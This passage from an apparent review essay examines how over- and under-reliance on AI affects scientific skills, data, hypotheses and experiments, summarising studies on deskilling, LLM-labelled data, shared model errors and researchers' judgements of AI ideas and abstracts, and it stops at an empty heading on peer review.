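Regular use of AI might weaken the expertise that people need to catch its errors. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI that flags adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, but made it available only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after.

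That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from the earlier patients. The doctors may also have kept their skill but made less effort. The researchers suggest that clinicians become less motivated and less focused when they work without a tool they are used to. Doctors could regain their concentration quickly once the tool was gone for good, whereas they would need practice to regain a lost skill.

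This loss has to be weighed against the gain from AI. In two randomized trials that Sánchez reviews, AI assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, or by about 14 and 9 percentage points. If unassisted detection really falls by 6 points and these gains carry over to other clinics, AI would increase overall detection as long as doctors used it in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. A clinic that lost access to AI would find fewer adenomas than before it adopted AI.

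Lenharo also reports a similar finding from a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but people who rely on any machine for a long time lose practice in the same way.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". This could matter more for students and junior researchers than for established scientists. In a randomized trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, and half of them were prompted to use an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that on a quiz about the task afterwards, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code,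 a skill they would need to check the assistant's work. The trial measured what people learned from a single task, not the loss of an established skill or the effect of months of use.

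## Models of how misplaced trust distorts hypotheses and experiments

Scientists who rely on a wrong prediction may never discover the error, because the prediction can determine what evidence they collect next. They may lack the kind of feedback a doctor may get when a misdiagnosed patient fails to recover. Reliance errors can affect which hypotheses scientists propose and test, what they record as data, and therefore the data used to train the next model.

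Researchers have studied these effects mainly with mathematical models, simulations and reanalyses of existing data. Such work can show what would happen if scientists trusted an AI model too much or too little, but not how often they do.

### Choosing which compounds to test

Suppose a laboratory has a library of 10,000 compounds, of which 100 are active against a disease. A model flags 80 of the active compounds (80%) and 495 of the inactive ones (5%). Its precision, the share of flagged compounds that are active, is therefore 80 out of 575, or about 14%. The laboratory has the budget for 200 tests.

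| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Test 200 of the flagged compounds | About 28 active compounds found |
| Ignore the model and test 200 compounds at random | About 2 active compounds found |
| Accept all the flags without testing | 575 compounds believed active, of which 86% are not |

In this example, the laboratory misses about 26 discoveries if it ignores the model. If it accepts the model's flags without testing them, it records many false discoveries. The model's flags are so often wrong because active compounds are rare. If half of the library were active, the same model would have a precision of 94%.

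Testing the flagged compounds is the best of the three policies, but it may not seem so to the chemist, who sees about 172 of the 200 predictions fail. Participants in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors. A chemist who reacted the same way might abandon a model whose flagged compounds are 14 times as likely to be active as compounds picked at random.

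#### Why missed compounds stay missed

The model also fails to flag 20 active compounds. Nobody tests them, so no experiment reveals the mistake. If the chemist used the test results to estimate what share of active compounds the model catches, the estimate would be 100% instead of the true 80%, because every compound known to be active is one the model flagged.

The active compounds the model missed are hard to find because they make up only about one in 471 of the 9,425 unflagged compounds. If the laboratory spent all 200 tests on unflagged compounds, it would have a 65% chance of finding no active ones. That result would not be very reassuring, since it would occur about 12% of the time even if 100 of the unflagged compounds were active. Moving 20 tests from flagged to unflagged compounds would lose about three discoveries and gain 0.04 on average. For a single screen, it therefore makes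 sense to test only the compounds the model flags.

There is more reason to test some unflagged compounds if the laboratory will use the results to train the next model. Suppose the 20 missed compounds belong to a chemical family that the original training data did not cover. The 200 new results include many false alarms, so a retrained model may learn to flag fewer inactive compounds, which would raise its precision. But the results include no compounds from the missing family, so they give the new model no basis for scoring that family higher. The chemist would see precision improve while the model continued to miss active compounds from that family.

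This conclusion depends on the missed compounds being unlike the tested ones. If they resemble the 28 discoveries, retraining may find some of them.

Some designs for automated searches include random tests. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) simulates a search through 1,434 candidate molecules in which the model learns only from candidates whose results are already known. Each of the model's choices has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random candidate. In the screening example, 20 random tests of unflagged compounds per round would find a missed active compound about once every 24 rounds, so they would close the gap slowly.

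### Gaps and shortcuts in the training data

Human habits create similar gaps without AI. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, examined 5,010 published crystal structures of metal oxides made using organic molecules called amines. Chemists had used 415 different amines, but the most popular 17% appeared in 79% of the structures.

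Jia and colleagues ran 548 reactions under randomly chosen conditions to test whether the popular amines worked better than the others. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of 27 popular amines and 21 of 28 others. An amine's popularity therefore had little to do with how well it worked.

They then trained one model on 467 reactions that chemists had chosen and another on 370 random reactions. On 110 new reactions, the first model's predictions were right 69% of the time and the second's 79%. Of the reactions that succeeded, the first model correctly predicted 46% and the second 85%. The models gave different predictions for 23 reactions. The model trained on chemists' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded, and researchers who trusted it would have skipped them.

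The new reactions also had randomly chosen conditions, which favoured the model trained on random reactions. In a further laboratory test, each model predicted successful reactions for two amines, and the model trained on chemists' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12. But for six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made unique predictions of success, and at least one of these proved right for each amine. So the random data mainly helped to find reactions that chemists would not normally try.

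Published data also lack failures. According to *Survey on Recent Progress of AI for Chemistry* (2025), chemists tend to record successful reactions and overlook failed ones. The survey describes a team that used a robot to recreate failed attempts at making a metal-organic framework, a type of porous crystal. After adding these failures to their data, the team found better conditions for making the crystal than any previously reported.

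#### Learning who made a molecule

A model may also learn about chemists instead of chemistry. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested this with ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured biological activity. They first trained a model to guess from a molecule's structure which of 1,815 prolific authors had published it. The right author was among its top five guesses 60% of the time.

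They then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule would be active against a protein. This model received only the protein's name and the first model's guesses about the author. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means every active molecule ranks above every inactive one. A similar model that received the molecule's structure scored 0.656.

A model could therefore do fairly well on such data by recognising the style of a laboratory that often works on a particular protein. This shortcut would help little with a new kind of molecule, for which a chemist most needs a prediction. However, the experiment does not show that ordinary models take the shortcut. The guesses about authors came from the molecules' structures, and Blevins and Quigley found that these guesses preserved much of the structural information. Both models were also weak, so stronger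 ones may learn more chemistry.

### Treating predictions as measurements

Scientists often use a model to label data that would take too long to label by hand. If they then treat the labels as measurements, the model's errors become errors in the findings.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare support for a policy in two groups of social media posts. In truth, 60% of posts in the first group and 40% in the second are supportive. The researcher uses a classifier that recognises 80% of the supportive posts (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 90% of the others (its specificity). The share of posts that it labels supportive is:

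measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

For the first group, this is 0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 52%, and for the second it is 38%. The difference has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 14, but a researcher could detect it just as reliably with about twice as many posts.

The damage is worse if the classifier makes different errors in the two groups. For example, people in the second group may use more sarcasm, and the classifier may mistake many of their sarcastic posts for support. The table shows what happens as the classifier's specificity in that group falls, assuming the groups are the same size.

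| Specificity in the second group | Labels that are correct overall | Measured support, first group | Measured support, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 52% | 38% |
| 70% | 79% | 52% | 50% |
| 60% | 76% | 52% | 56% |

At a specificity of 70%, the difference almost vanishes, although overall accuracy has fallen by only six points. At 60%, the difference has the wrong sign. Collecting more posts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

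Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating 10,000 patient records. They set a new drug's effect on the risk of a side effect at 1.0 on a statistical scale. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate but missed side effects mainly in treated patients gave a worse estimate of 0.37, which would make the drug seem safer than it was. Labels that were 93.8% accurate but missed side effects mainly in untreated patients gave 1.43.

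They also reanalysed real studies with labels from LLMs. In a randomized trial of a literacy programme, the estimated effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 with human graders' scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with scores from eight LLMs. The LLM whose scores agreed most closely with the human graders' scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some LLMs reproduced the original finding that officials got credit for good economic news, while labels from others suggested that officials got the blame for bad news. The human labels may contain errors too, but because the LLMs contradicted one another, at least some of them must have been wrong.

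#### Wrong conclusions from LLM labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often researchers who label data with an LLM would reach a wrong conclusion because of their choice of model, prompt or settings. They call this "LLM hacking", whether it is accidental or deliberate. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and collected 13 million labels from 18 LLMs. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and again with LLM labels. They counted a conclusion from LLM labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

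The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, averaged across two kinds of case. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy but still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

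Choosing models and prompts to get a significant result made false positives much more common. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result.

Some of the 31% reflects how Baumann and colleagues counted errors. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the human labels put a result just inside the usual significance threshold and the LLM labels put it just outside, even though the two results were nearly the same. Errors were most common near the threshold but also occurred far from it. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which may not be what a social scientist would study. The study tested models available by 2025, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3. Larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones, so current models probably do better.

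This study used real labels with real errors, but no scientist decided whether to trust the labels. The 31% is therefore the risk to a researcher who accepts the labels as they are, not the share of published findings that are wrong. The paper also offers some evidence about researchers' standards, from a review of 93 papers that tested LLMs for labelling or advised on their use. Of these, 85 recommended LLMs, and 48 of the 85 disregarded validation. Researchers who label a sample by hand can correct their estimates for a model's errors, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains.

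### Errors shared across laboratories

Scientists normally correct errors by having different people repeat the work, but this is less effective if they all rely on the same model. If five laboratories screen the library of 10,000 compounds with the same model, all five will miss the same 20 active compounds. If they use five models that each miss 20% of active compounds independently, the chance that all five miss a given active compound is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Two teams that label posts with the same faulty classifier will both find almost no difference between the groups, and each will appear to confirm the other's result.

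Real models fall between these extremes. Yang and Wang found that pairs of leading LLMs disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions in a test of knowledge and reasoning, so a second model can expose some of the first one's errors. But two models that are each right 70% of the time would disagree on at least 42% of questions if their errors were independent. No leading pair disagreed that often, so models with that accuracy must share many of their errors. Switching models is also unlikely to help if both learned from data with the same gaps.

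Errors can also spread through the scientific literature. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs out with use. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication found little evidence for it. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose the theory as a promising basis for new research. If its proposals led to papers that later systems retrieved, the theory would seem to have more support.

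Chauhan's model of this process starts with the gap between how often published hypotheses appear successful and how often they hold up. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that 92% of published hypotheses appear successful and 36% replicate, a gap of 56 percentage points. The model also assumes that an AI system exaggerates positive evidence by a factor of 1.4 when retrieving papers, 1.3 when writing about them and 1.2 when evaluating the result. Together, these factors multiply the gap by about 2.2.

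That figure is not a measurement, because Chauhan bases the three factors loosely on research about related biases. Multiplying 0.56 by 2.2 also gives more than 1, which is impossible for a gap between two proportions, so Chauhan calls the result an index. A more basic problem is that the model requires every factor to be at least 1. This rules out the possibility that AI could reduce the bias, for example by finding failed replications that a scientist would have overlooked. The model shows how small biases in the same direction can compound, but not that AI has made the literature worse.

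### Which hypotheses scientists consider

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that trust in AI can narrow science without scientists noticing. They describe three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do, for instance because a model predicts it accurately.
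- **Exploratory breadth:** scientists believe they are considering every hypothesis they could test, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity:** scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all points of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers.

A chemist who tests only the compounds a model flags, but believes the search has covered the whole library, has an illusion of exploratory breadth. This is a separate mistake from following the model, because a chemist can test the same compounds and remember that 9,425 others remain untested. The illusion matters because a scientist who has it sees no reason to look elsewhere.

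The argument is conceptual, and most of the experiments behind it did not test scientists. One finding it draws on is that people who search the internet for explanations tend to overestimate their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett also suggest that people are likely to trust AI in science, partly because they trust it more with objective tasks. The later analysis by Qin and colleagues weakens that point, since it found no such pattern for analytical tasks.

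There is better evidence that convenient tools influence which questions researchers ask. When online studies became popular in social science, researchers used questionnaires, which are easy to run online, more than measures of behaviour. A possible objection is that every new method favours some questions and AI may be no different. Messeri and Crockett accept that many of the risks are not unique to AI, but argue that AI is more dangerous in this respect because it has so many uses and because scientists may treat it as a superhuman colleague. They have not shown that the questions scientists neglect are more valuable than the ones AI helps them answer.

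AI predictions of experimental results could also discourage scientists from pursuing unusual ideas. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* describes a test in which LLMs predicted the results of neuroscience studies with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The researchers warned that scientists might skip a study if the AI's prediction contradicts their hypothesis.

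Suppose scientists propose 100 studies, half of which would succeed, and drop those that an AI with this accuracy predicts will fail. They would avoid about 41 failures but lose about 9 successes. That may be a good trade if studies are expensive. But nobody would learn which of the dropped studies would have succeeded, and those might include the most surprising results.

### Random and theory-led experiments

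Simulations suggest that scientists can collect misleading evidence just by letting their current theory guide their experiments. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists who explore an artificial world with up to 100 measurable properties. Each simulated scientist's theory is a small neural network that has to summarise the data in a few patterns. The scientists run experiments, update their theories and share what they find.

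Some of the groups look for confirmation by testing cases similar to those their theory already explains well. Others test cases their theory explains badly, cases on which two theories disagree, or cases unlike any they have seen. The rest choose their experiments at random.

Across 9,060 simulations, groups that chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories of the world as a whole, and those that sought confirmation developed the least accurate. The order almost reversed when Dubova and colleagues judged each theory only on the data its group had collected. By that standard, the only one a real scientist could apply, confirmation seemed to work best, because the groups that used it had collected data that were easy to explain.

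These simulations don't include AI. Their results apply to AI only if following an AI model's recommendations resembles one of the simulated strategies, as it would if the model recommended cases similar to its past successes.

The simulations also make several assumptions that favour random choice. All experiments require the same resources, and the score depends on how well a theory describes the entire world, so groups gain nothing by specialising. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, instead judged simulated scientists only on the region their own community studied. The scientists still overestimated how good their theories were, and did so more when they preferred to copy theories that seemed successful, because copying removed poor theories but also left fewer alternatives to explore.

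A larger limitation is that many scientists are looking for something rare and do not need to describe everything. In the screening example, random choice finds only 2 active compounds, while the model finds 28. Tests on real data also favour guided choices. *ScreenShot* (2026) used data from earlier screens to compare ways of choosing drug combinations to test. In one dataset, a method that adapted to earlier results recovered 84.8% of the top hits, compared with 75.8% for random choice. The adaptive method spent the first third of its budget on a varied sample, so it did not rely on the model alone.

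Guided experiments can also lead to correct theories. *auto-psych* (2026) describes AI agents that propose theories, design experiments and analyse the data. In simulated tests on what makes a series of coin flips look random, the agents reliably recovered the model that produced the data. But psychologists have studied this problem for decades, so the range of plausible theories was already fairly clear.

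Dubova and colleagues accept that guided choices can speed up learning when scientists already understand the problem well, but argue that such methods are fragile and can mislead if the initial understanding is wrong. In their simulations, giving each scientist up to 100 random observations at the start did not make theory-led experiments better than random ones.

Experiments cannot be chosen purely at random, because someone has to decide which ones to choose from. Jia and colleagues recommend that chemists list the options, exclude those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choose at random from the rest. This suits a laboratory collecting training data better than one that needs an active compound quickly.

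### Novel and incremental projects

Economic theory suggests that AI could make research less ambitious even if nobody trusts it too much. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) models questions as points on a line. Questions close together have similar answers, so people can guess an unknown answer from known ones nearby, but less reliably as the distance grows. Scientists choose how far beyond existing knowledge to go, and earn more when their discoveries help other people make better decisions.

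In the model, AI perfectly answers every question between two known points if the points are close enough together. For example, it might predict the effect of a 30 mg dose of a drug from the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg. If the points are too far apart, the AI is no help.

With one simple choice of units, the value of a discovery at distance *d* from existing knowledge is:

without AI: *d* − *d*² ÷ 6, for distances up to 3

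with AI, if *d* is within its range: *d*

If research costs almost nothing, a scientist without AI goes a distance of 3, where the discovery is worth 3 − 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5. The effect of AI then depends on the AI's range.

| Range of the AI | Value of a discovery at the edge of that range | Scientist's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Go to 3 and ignore the AI |
| 2 | 2 | Go to 2, a less novel project |
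| 4 | 4 | Go to 4, a more novel project |

A moderately capable AI therefore makes research less novel, while a very capable one makes it more novel. When research costs are high enough, AI no longer reduces novelty at moderate levels of capability.

Gans does not consider the less novel projects a mistake. If AI can reliably fill in everything up to a discovery at a distance of 2, that discovery is worth more than one at a distance of 3. So evidence that scientists who use AI choose safer topics would not be enough to show automation bias.

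The model makes strong assumptions. It leaves out scientists' concern for publications and careers, which may not depend on how useful their discoveries are. It also assumes that AI only fills gaps between known results, which poorly describes systems that now produce new results. For simplicity, Gans assumes that the AI's answers are perfect, and argues that a gradual decline in accuracy would make the transitions smoother without changing the overall pattern.

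That reply does not cover the case where people misjudge the AI's range. If the true range is 2 units but scientists believe it is 4, they will make discoveries 4 units away and expect the AI to fill in the gap. People who then accept the AI's answers will act on unreliable information. If the true range is 4 units but scientists believe it is 1, they will ignore the AI and make discoveries only 3 units away, missing the more valuable discovery at 4.

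## Experiments in which researchers work with or judge AI output

Models can show how misplaced trust in AI would affect research, but measuring how often researchers misplace their trust requires testing them. Most such tests date from 2024 or later. In these tests, researchers checked published results, judged hypotheses, edited abstracts or reviewed papers. Few of the tests recorded whether each piece of AI output was right, which makes it hard to tell over-reliance from sensible use.

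### Checking published results with ChatGPT

Researchers who used ChatGPT to check published papers found fewer serious errors than researchers who worked without it. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The 288 participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked in 103 teams. Each team received a paper from a leading social science journal, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up).

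The organisers randomly assigned teams to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
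| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

After statistical adjustment, human-only teams found about one more major error (one that could affect the paper's claims) than AI-assisted teams, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.7. The two groups did not clearly differ in the number of minor errors they found or in the time they took. In later focus groups, members of AI-assisted teams nevertheless said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

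Automation bias could produce this result. A team that asks ChatGPT to look for errors may stop searching when ChatGPT finds none, and so miss whatever ChatGPT missed. But AI-assisted teams may also have spent time writing prompts that human-only teams spent reading code. Using ChatGPT may also have drawn their attention to small problems, since they found slightly more minor errors than human-only teams did. To establish automation bias, researchers would have to compare each missed error with ChatGPT's output about that part of the code, which they can do because Brodeur and colleagues have published the transcripts.

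Other results in the paper weaken the case for automation bias. Among AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, although this could be due to chance. If relying on ChatGPT made teams miss errors, heavier users should have found fewer. The organisers knew of some errors before the events, so these are the closest the study has to planted errors. Teams missed about 85% of them on average across all conditions. AI-assisted teams missed only 4 percentage points more than human-only teams, which could also be due to chance.

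The AI-led teams' results show how well ChatGPT could do the job in 2024, but not how much researchers choose to rely on it, because the rules gave those teams no choice. All teams with AI used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current systems. A better model would catch more errors, and AI-assisted teams might find more than human-only teams, but they could still overlook the errors the model missed.

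### Judging ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can overrate AI output even when they do not know its source. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, wrote research ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether an expert or an LLM had written them. The reviewers rated the LLM's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

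In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same group then tested how the ideas turned out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out an idea from either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human expert. The participants spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts scored the finished projects from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

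| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas began 0.8 points ahead overall and ended 0.6 points behind, although with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours, compared with 113), which may have lowered the scores. But reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas equally faithfully and written equally good code.

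The reviewers had difficulty telling good ideas from bad ones on paper. This was not automation bias, because they did not know which ideas came from AI. Scores given before the work was done were mostly weak predictors of scores given after it, and AI ideas that seemed more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects. A scientist who picks AI ideas by how promising they look may therefore choose badly even without any special trust in AI.

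### Scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scientists' reactions to AI ideas. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted each paper's question and the relevant background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. The researchers then had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses, and asked each author to rate five that addressed their own paper's question.

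Of the roughly 112,000 scientists invited, only 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 valid ratings. Participants scored each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they would be to study it for a new paper. They resembled the other invited scientists in age, publications, citations and earlier use of AI, but may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

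Scientists preferred hypotheses they thought were likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, on a nine-point scale, their willingness to study it rose by 0.31 points. An extra point added 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

Choosing probable hypotheses makes sense for a scientist who cannot risk a failed experiment, but less sense for one who wants to learn as much as possible from each test. On the survey's scale, 5 meant a hypothesis was equally likely to be true or false, and 9 meant it was very likely true even without an experiment. A reliable test of a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true provides 1 bit of information, the same as a coin flip. If the chance is 90%, the test provides 0.47 bits on average. Biologists and medical scientists preferred probable hypotheses more strongly than social scientists did, perhaps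 because their experiments cost more.

Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Each 0.1 increase in this score raised willingness to study a hypothesis by about 0.13 points, roughly as much as an extra point for novelty. Scientists rated similar hypotheses as more probable and more feasible but less novel, and the preference remained after the analysis accounted for those ratings.

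When senior and junior scientists rated AI hypotheses equally highly, the senior scientists were less willing to study them. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing than the least cited, about the same effect as a half-point drop in rated probability. The difference comes mainly from social science, where it was 0.51 points. The paper describes senior scientists in every field as more sceptical, but its estimates imply a difference of only about 0.06 points in biology.

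#### Which of these findings show aversion

None of these findings establishes algorithm aversion, because the scientists knew that an AI had produced the hypotheses and did not rate any from people for comparison. A senior scientist with a full research programme might be just as unwilling to take up a colleague's idea, much as the national security professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms.

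The reluctance of senior social scientists is the best candidate for algorithm aversion, because differences in rated quality do not explain it. An experimenter could test for aversion by showing them the same hypotheses attributed to either an AI or a colleague. The preferences for probable and familiar hypotheses are weaker candidates, because scientists might have them whatever the source of the ideas. Scientists also have the equipment and skills to test familiar ideas, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias.

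The study also does not show whether scientists were too sceptical or too generous, because it did not test which hypotheses were true. Social scientists rated AI hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than other scientists did, which may accurately reflect what LLMs can do in their field. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and scientists might rate hypotheses from newer models more highly.

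#### Using AI to judge the hypotheses

Three LLMs that rated the same hypotheses were poor at predicting the scientists' ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. The LLMs gave most hypotheses similar scores, slightly above the middle of the scale. A laboratory that used one of them to shortlist ideas would often discard ideas its own scientists would have rated highly.

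Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' ratings. Its biology version correctly identified which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, they found that when one peer reviewer prefers one of two conference papers, another reviewer agrees 61% of the time. But predicting a scientist's opinion is different from predicting whether a hypothesis is true, and the model has probably also learned scientists' tendency to find familiar ideas more believable.

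### Missing null hypotheses

A scientist who picks from an LLM's suggestions may seldom see a null hypothesis, which states that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Scientists seldom propose null hypotheses themselves, but every LLM that Bao and colleagues tested proposed them even less often. The researchers suggest that LLMs learn this tendency from the literature, which contains few null results.

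The comparison slightly favours people, because their hypotheses came from finished papers and some authors may have known their results when they wrote them. The program that identified null hypotheses learned from LLM-written examples, so it may be less accurate on real papers than its 99.5% score in testing suggests. A scientist can ask an LLM for null hypotheses, so the risk is greater for someone who treats its first list as a full set of options, which Messeri and Crockett would call an illusion of exploratory breadth.

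#### Changes in 39 million papers

Bao and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that reported no null findings had been falling, but it rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where scientists use more AI. The range of topics in medicine widened at first and then narrowed.

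The timing fits LLMs having caused the rise but does not prove it, because other things changed in the same years. Even if LLMs did cause the rise, the research itself may not have changed, because an abstract polished with an LLM may omit a null result that the paper reports. Comparing the abstracts with the full papers would help to separate these explanations.

#### Simulating the effect on a field

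Bao and colleagues also built a simulation of how AI could affect a whole field. In simplified form, each study reports:

estimate = true effect + shared bias + the study's own error

AI lets a field run more studies but also makes their errors more alike. If each study's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* studies is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*. Running more studies reduces only the second term, so the variance can't fall below *ρ*.

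The simulation assumes that a field has 3 studies with a correlation of 0.01 if nobody uses AI, and 30 studies with a correlation of 0.20 if AI does everything. By the formula, AI then reduces the variance from 0.34 to 0.23. But if the field already has 30 studies and AI raises the number to 300, with the same change in correlation, the variance grows from 0.04 to 0.20. Under these assumptions, young fields therefore benefit more from AI than mature ones.

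The full simulation adds a shared bias and the loss of null results. It assumes that 90% of null results go unpublished when people do the research and 98% when AI does. On a measure of knowledge where 1 is perfect, the simulated field scored 0.47 with this loss and 0.76 without it. These scores follow from values the researchers chose, so they show how the harm could arise but not how large it is. The simulation also makes AI worse than people in every respect except speed, and AI that helped scientists find each other's errors would change the result.

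### Editing and reading abstracts

Scientists who are averse to AI writing should change an abstract more when they know that an AI wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 297 people who had studied computer science, most of them still students. Each participant edited three abstracts of published papers, either the originals or versions by GPT-4o, and some were told whether a human or an AI had written the text. Three reviewers, mostly graduate students, then compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing the edited abstract's source. Participants could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of the three reviewers accepted their abstract.

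| Who wrote the abstract | Editor knew the source | Average size of the edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 characters | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 characters | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 characters | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 characters | 77.3% |

Editors who knew that GPT-4o had written the abstract changed slightly less of it than editors who did not know, but this difference could be due to chance. Algorithm aversion predicts that they would change more. The reduction in editing was clearer when editors knew that a human had written the abstract.

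Editors also changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones when they did not know the source. Trust in AI cannot explain this, and the editors rated the AI abstracts as easier to read. Editors with doctorates made larger changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experience helps people notice the peculiarities of AI writing. The experiment measured how much people changed, and nobody planted false statements in the abstracts, so it cannot show whether editors would leave in a wrong claim because it read well.

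In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied how labels affect readers. The 69 participants had expertise in machine learning, and most had a doctorate or were working towards one. They read abstracts written by a human, written by an LLM from the full paper, or edited by an LLM. Those who had to guess the source were right in 35 of 98 cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written by an LLM.

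The table shows average trust in each kind of abstract, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by an LLM | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by an LLM | 0.51 | 0.54 |

On balance, readers trusted AI-written abstracts even when they knew the source, which is evidence against a strong aversion. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing the source increases trust, including in AI-written abstracts. Average trust rose for the other two kinds of abstract but hardly changed for AI-written ones. The labels may therefore have given human work an advantage it lacked when readers judged the text alone, though with so few readers this difference could be chance. The AI-written abstracts came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the lower rating of its labelled work may also reflect real weaknesses.

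When readers who knew the sources could choose among all three abstracts, they picked the LLM-edited one 55% of the time. They seem not to have objected to AI editing.

Labels may matter more for decisions about whole papers. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) say they know of no study testing whether a statement about AI use changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. All six AI reviewers they tested gave papers lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. The AI reviewers showed no clear penalty for AI help with writing, code or research. Human reviewers may react differently.

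### LLMs in peer review

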